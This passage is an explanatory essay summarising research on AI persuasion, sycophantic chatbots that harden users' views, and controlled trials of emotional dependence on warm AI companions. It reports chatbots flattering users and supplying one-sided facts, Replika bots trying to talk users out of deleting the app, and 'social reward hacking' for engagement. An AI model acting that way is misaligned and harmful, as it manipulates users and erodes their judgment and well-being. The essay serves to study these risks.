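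These experiments did not compare models with and without personal information, so the 0.43 points from "Levers" remain the best estimate of how much that information adds to persuasion. But they make it seem even less likely that profiling is the main danger, because someone who wanted to sway a country could give everyone much the same large number of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give power to the companies that build the models and decide which positions they will argue for. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied, so their own judgment would have given them little protection against falsehoods.

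Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers, and AISI notes that it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, fact-heavy political conversation with a chatbot.

### When the model agrees

Autopropaganda avoids that problem because people enjoy it. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested it most directly in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Researchers call a model "sycophantic" when it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily.

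Hedrih (2026) describes the design of the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some used a version instructed to affirm their views, some used one instructed to question them, and others used the model without special instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and health care as topics and used newer models.

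Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This suggests that users may not notice autopropaganda or correct for it.

In the third experiment, some agreeable chatbots offered facts that supported the user's side and others offered only validation. The one-sided facts hardened attitudes the most, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Facts therefore seem to account for most of a model's effect, whether it is changing someone's mind or confirming it, and an assistant that never flatters could still supply autopropaganda.

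An AI system could make someone more confident in a belief without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why with the standard rule for updating beliefs. Each new piece of evidence d multiplies the odds of a belief h against a rival h′ by p(d | h)/p(d | h′), the ratio of how likely the evidence is under each. Suppose someone starts at even odds and the system offers three independent facts, each twice as likely under their belief as under the rival. The odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But the system chose the facts because they fit the belief, so they are not a fair sample and don't justify that much confidence.

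In that paper's experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Among the 105 who used a GPT model with its default behavior, confidence in their own guess rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third. The task was not political, but the result suggests that a model can have this effect without being told to be agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that, in the study's experiments, advice from agreeable models left people in personal disputes more convinced that they were right.

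*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) found that people's own political positions ended up no more extreme after a chatbot agreed with them than after it disagreed. In the experiment, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and wrote down their position. A GPT-4.1 chatbot then spoke as a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges.

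This conflicts with Rathje's results, though perhaps less than it seems. Participants rated a summary of their own statement, which they had already checked and could edit, so many probably could not agree with it much more. But the disagreeing chatbots did not lower their agreement either, though it had plenty of room to fall. People's views may be harder to change on an issue they chose themselves than on one an experimenter gave them.

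Kim and colleagues found that the gap in warmth between participants' own party and the other one was largest after they talked to a chatbot from their own side that agreed with them. A politically personalized assistant would be roughly like this. The gap was about five points smaller, on average, when a chatbot from the other party agreed with them. Most of these differences had disappeared when participants answered again at least four weeks later. The experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison, so it cannot show whether the agreeable chatbot from their own side made feelings worse or just failed to improve them.

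### Months of use and memory

These experiments all tested short conversations, usually with a model that knew nothing about the person beforehand. Summerfield worries about an assistant that someone uses for months and that remembers them.

The closest experiments on memory focus on topics other than political persuasion. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a model on five consecutive days. The model received a summary of earlier conversations for one group, a profile drawn from a survey for another, and no personal information for a third. People's sense of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, not with personalization. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a longer trial of 20 daily sessions. Some people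 in it talked about politics and some had a personalized model, but the main results concern attachment to the chatbot.

Longer use matters because effects that fade can still build up. Suppose one conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month, roughly as in "Levers". With one conversation a month, the effect after n conversations is 10(1 − 0.4ⁿ)/(1 − 0.4), which levels off at about 17 points. Daily conversations would leave much less time for forgetting, so the limit would be higher if each one added as much as the last. Later conversations would probably add less, since people get used to the same arguments, but no experiment has measured how quickly that happens.

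No one has tested the comparison behind Summerfield's argument, which would mean giving some people a personal AI and others an ordinary feed for several months and tracking their political views. Such a trial would also have to let people choose what to ask and when to stop. In Kim's experiment, participants found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, so outside an experiment they might switch to an assistant that agreed with them.

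## AI companions: the controlled trials of emotional dependence

People may also come to enjoy the company of an assistant that remembers them and agrees with them. Summerfield told Publishers Weekly in 2024 that personalization would create "forms of dependence between humans and AI systems". His later trials concern emotional dependence, in which a user keeps relying on an AI system for company or comfort and finds it hard to stop, whether or not it does them good.

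In his Metacast interview, Summerfield said people tend to treat any technology as a person, especially AI, because it can talk back. By his count, two of the world's hundred most visited websites offered AI companions, which developers train to behave like a friend. He thinks companions do this well, but could attract people without doing it very well. He expects ordinary products to follow, and gives the deliberately silly example of the milk in your fridge becoming your best friend. Companies already use branding to make people feel about a product somewhat as they would about a person, and a product that could hold a conversation would make those feelings much stronger.

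Summerfield worries about the mental health of vulnerable people and minors, and he mentioned people who had taken their own lives under the influence of an AI companion. He also thinks people talk too little about the power companies gain over users who are attached to their products. Some of that power is already visible. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), which Summerfield co-wrote, describes users who were heartbroken when a companion app changed its policy on sexual content, and others who grieved when a service closed. Replika chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

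Summerfield would still let most adults make their own choices. He does not want to "legislate against frivolity", even if people spend more time on TikTok than is good for them. He pointed out that alcohol is addictive too, and that he would probably have a beer after the interview. He would be more cautious about especially vulnerable people, because techniques that only waste most people's time can seriously harm them.

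### Reward and control

Summerfield thinks that psychologists have paid too much attention to reward and too little to control, by which he means predictable influence on the world. He argues that once people are warm and fed, they care most about control. A small child who throws dinner on the floor, or cries to bring a parent, is finding out what they can control.

He suggests measuring control by the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens afterwards. This is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

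I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the action, S is the later state of the world, and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose someone has two buttons, one that turns on a lamp and one that turns on a fan, and presses each equally often. An observer who doesn't know which button the person pressed faces two equally likely outcomes, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing which button it was removes all of that uncertainty, so the person has 1 bit of control.

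Suppose a fault turns on the wrong device a quarter of the time. An observer who knows which button was pressed still has −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81 bits, of uncertainty, so only 0.19 bits of control remain. If the wrong device came on half the time, there would be no control left.

People can therefore get many rewards without any control over when they come, for example if a companion replies warmly half the time, whatever its user writes. Summerfield said that unpredictable rewards are the best way to train animals, including people. People want to learn how to make the reward come, and if they can't, they keep trying. His interviewer had met the makers of a companion platform who were proud that their average session lasted 90 minutes.

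This formula explains compulsive gambling better than it explains attachment to a companion that is always kind. If the companion's warmth never varies, the user has no control over it, but there is also nothing unpredictable to keep them trying. Summerfield's trials did not vary how predictable the rewards were, so they can show whether people become attached to an AI system but not whether unpredictable rewards are the reason.

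### Adjusting a model's warmth

Summerfield's group ran two trials with 3,532 British adults between April and June 2025. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports both trials. It was published that December, with Summerfield as a joint last author. The experimenters used one of Meta's Llama models and adjusted how strongly it acted as if it wanted a relationship with its user.

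Each layer of an LLM represents text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list, which researchers add to the numbers at one layer to change the model's behavior. If h is the list at that layer and v is the vector, the model continues with h + λv, where λ sets the strength and direction of the change. The experimenters trained v on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. Adding v made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

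With λ at 1, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while at −1 it was cold and formal. Written instructions can produce a similar range, but users can override them in conversation. In simulated conversations, requests to be less friendly lowered the scores of instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale but barely changed those of strongly steered models.

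In the main trial, 2,026 people talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The experimenters randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics, with a model that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. In the other trial, 1,506 people used the same range of models in a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

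### Liking and wanting

After each conversation, people rated the model from 0 to 100. Over the month, warm models (those with λ above 0) scored 7.4 points higher for likeability than cold ones (those with λ below 0), but no higher for helpfulness. After the first conversation, people found warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and become more interested in the cold ones.

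People's desire for more conversations did not fade in the same way. Each Friday, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with warm models and rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Those who had used a warm model also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

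At the end of the study, the experimenters announced that they were shutting down the servers and let people say goodbye to the model, for no extra pay. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had used it once. This is weaker evidence of attachment than it seems, because people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest model, perhaps to see how it would respond. Overall, the goodbye rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold models.

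People usually want things because they enjoy them. When wanting persists while enjoyment fades, something other than pleasure must be bringing the person back, as happens in severe cases with drugs and gambling. This pattern is a sign of dependence but not proof of it, since excitement also fades in happy marriages while attachment deepens. But those couples usually come to understand each other better, whereas in the trial people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer models.

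The experimenters found that 23.4% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. Warmth accounts for only some of these cases. The experimenters estimated that the share was 5 percentage points higher among people who used a warm model than among those who used a cold one. It was about 8 points higher among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model than among those who discussed politics with a cold one. The cases were identified from participants' ratings, not diagnoses. Participants were paid to keep talking, so the trial could not show whether any of them would have found it hard to stop.

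Attachment was strongest at a λ of 0.5, and people liked the model less at 1. The experimenters also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.27, so a company would only have to make its model a little warmer to make customers more attached. This supports Summerfield's point about company power, since a setting that users never saw changed how much they wanted the product.

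Memory made little difference in Summerfield's trial. It moved people's view of the model about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend", while warmth moved it 14.5 points, and people thought warm models were more personalized even when they were not. Memory's small effect counts against his prediction that personalization would create dependence, as does Akbulut and colleagues' finding that closeness grew mainly with repeated use. However, the model with memory in Summerfield's trial had only summaries of a few weeks of short chats. An assistant that handled someone's email and calendar would have far more information about them, and might be much harder to replace.

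Summerfield had also told Publishers Weekly that people would come to treat AI "as if" it were sentient. People who had used a warm model for a month rated AI systems in general 11 points higher for seeming conscious than people who had used a cold one, and about 5 points higher for really being conscious. Most still doubted that AI is conscious.

### Well-being

Using a warm model for a month did not measurably improve or harm people's emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or their social health (loneliness and contact with others). People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month.

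People who discussed personal problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.09 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The personal conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm, because people who discussed politics daily had better emotional health than those who did so in a single session, while discussing personal problems daily made no difference. But the experimenters did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

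Much of the other evidence of benefit comes from users' own accounts. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some users say a companion eased their loneliness or helped them through suicidal thoughts. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they cannot show how the same people would have fared without the companion.

The trials provide little evidence about the people Summerfield worries about most, because they drew participants from the general population and included no minors. The results also did not point to a small vulnerable group that regulators could easily protect. Heavy AI users felt 11 points sadder at the end of each week's conversations than people who had rarely or never used AI, and were 20 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. Lonelier people found the conversations less engaging but wanted more AI companionship in future. These differences did not depend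 on whether people had emotional conversations with a warm model. A law that protects heavy users and lonely people without restricting other adults would be much harder to write than one that sets a minimum age.

### Taking advice from AI, and going without it

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial by Summerfield's group, in which 2,302 British people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, as did about 60% of the control group, whose chatbot also gave some advice.

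People followed the advice more than 60% of the time even when the problem was serious or the advice had large consequences. Giving the model personal details raised the rate only from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter replaced these before anyone saw them. But people who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed hobbies, and at the follow-up they were no better off.

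The trial suggests that a company's model can influence what people do as well as what they think, although people may have overstated how much advice they followed. One conversation cannot make someone dependent, and the trial did not test whether people who have grown attached to a model might follow its advice even more readily.

Researchers can also study dependence by asking people to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI.

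Few of these people used AI mainly for company, as 84% said they used it most often for productivity. While they went without it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The fall in loneliness was small, and participants knew how long they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers. Even so, the result fits a suggestion in *Neural steering vectors* that any harm may come from heavy AI use displacing healthier activities rather than from the conversations themselves. If so, heavy users could lose touch with other people even if they never think of AI as a friend.

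### Young people and loneliness

The trials excluded minors, so the evidence on teenagers comes mostly from surveys. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people who use AI companions also have human friends.

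The survey cannot show whether AI companions make people lonely, because the same pattern would appear if lonely people were more likely to use them. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others use AI as a friend. Then 100 of the 300 users are lonely (33%), compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%). Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, although in this example AI has not affected anyone's loneliness.

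Something else could also cause both the loneliness and the AI use. A teenager might be lonely and turn to AI because they have no adult to confide in. Gallup said its findings could not settle the matter, according to Gault. Random assignment avoids this problem by making the groups alike, on average, before anyone uses the AI. But it would be hard to justify assigning lonely teenagers to spend months with a companion that might harm them. Researchers could instead ask some existing users to take a break, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users.

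### What designers could do

In their paper on what they call "socioaffective alignment", Kirk and colleagues argue that developers should judge an AI system partly by how it changes its user over time. Someone who becomes attached to a system may come to want different things and to judge it less critically, so the system can influence the standard it is supposed to meet. Work on alignment usually assumes instead that people's goals are fixed and that an AI system must learn them.

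The paper warns of "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings while harming its user's long-term well-being. The later trials show how this could happen without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on people's preferences after a single interaction, which is when warm models seemed most engaging in the trials. By the twentieth conversation, that advantage had fallen by more than half.

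Kirk and colleagues want designers to include ways to spot harmful patterns early, and to help users notice habits they would not approve of on reflection. They also suggest making some tasks harder to hand over, so that people keep their skills, and designing companions that support human relationships instead of replacing them. These measures would give users more of the control that Summerfield thinks they need.

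Companies may have little reason to do any of it. Stanford University (2026), describing experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reports that agreeable advice made people less empathetic but that they still preferred it. Replika's chief executive has said of a companion that is always there and never criticizes, "how can you not fall in love with that?" In Summerfield's trial, people found the colder models more engaging over the weeks, but they were being paid to come back. Ordinary users might have switched to a warmer model after the first conversation.
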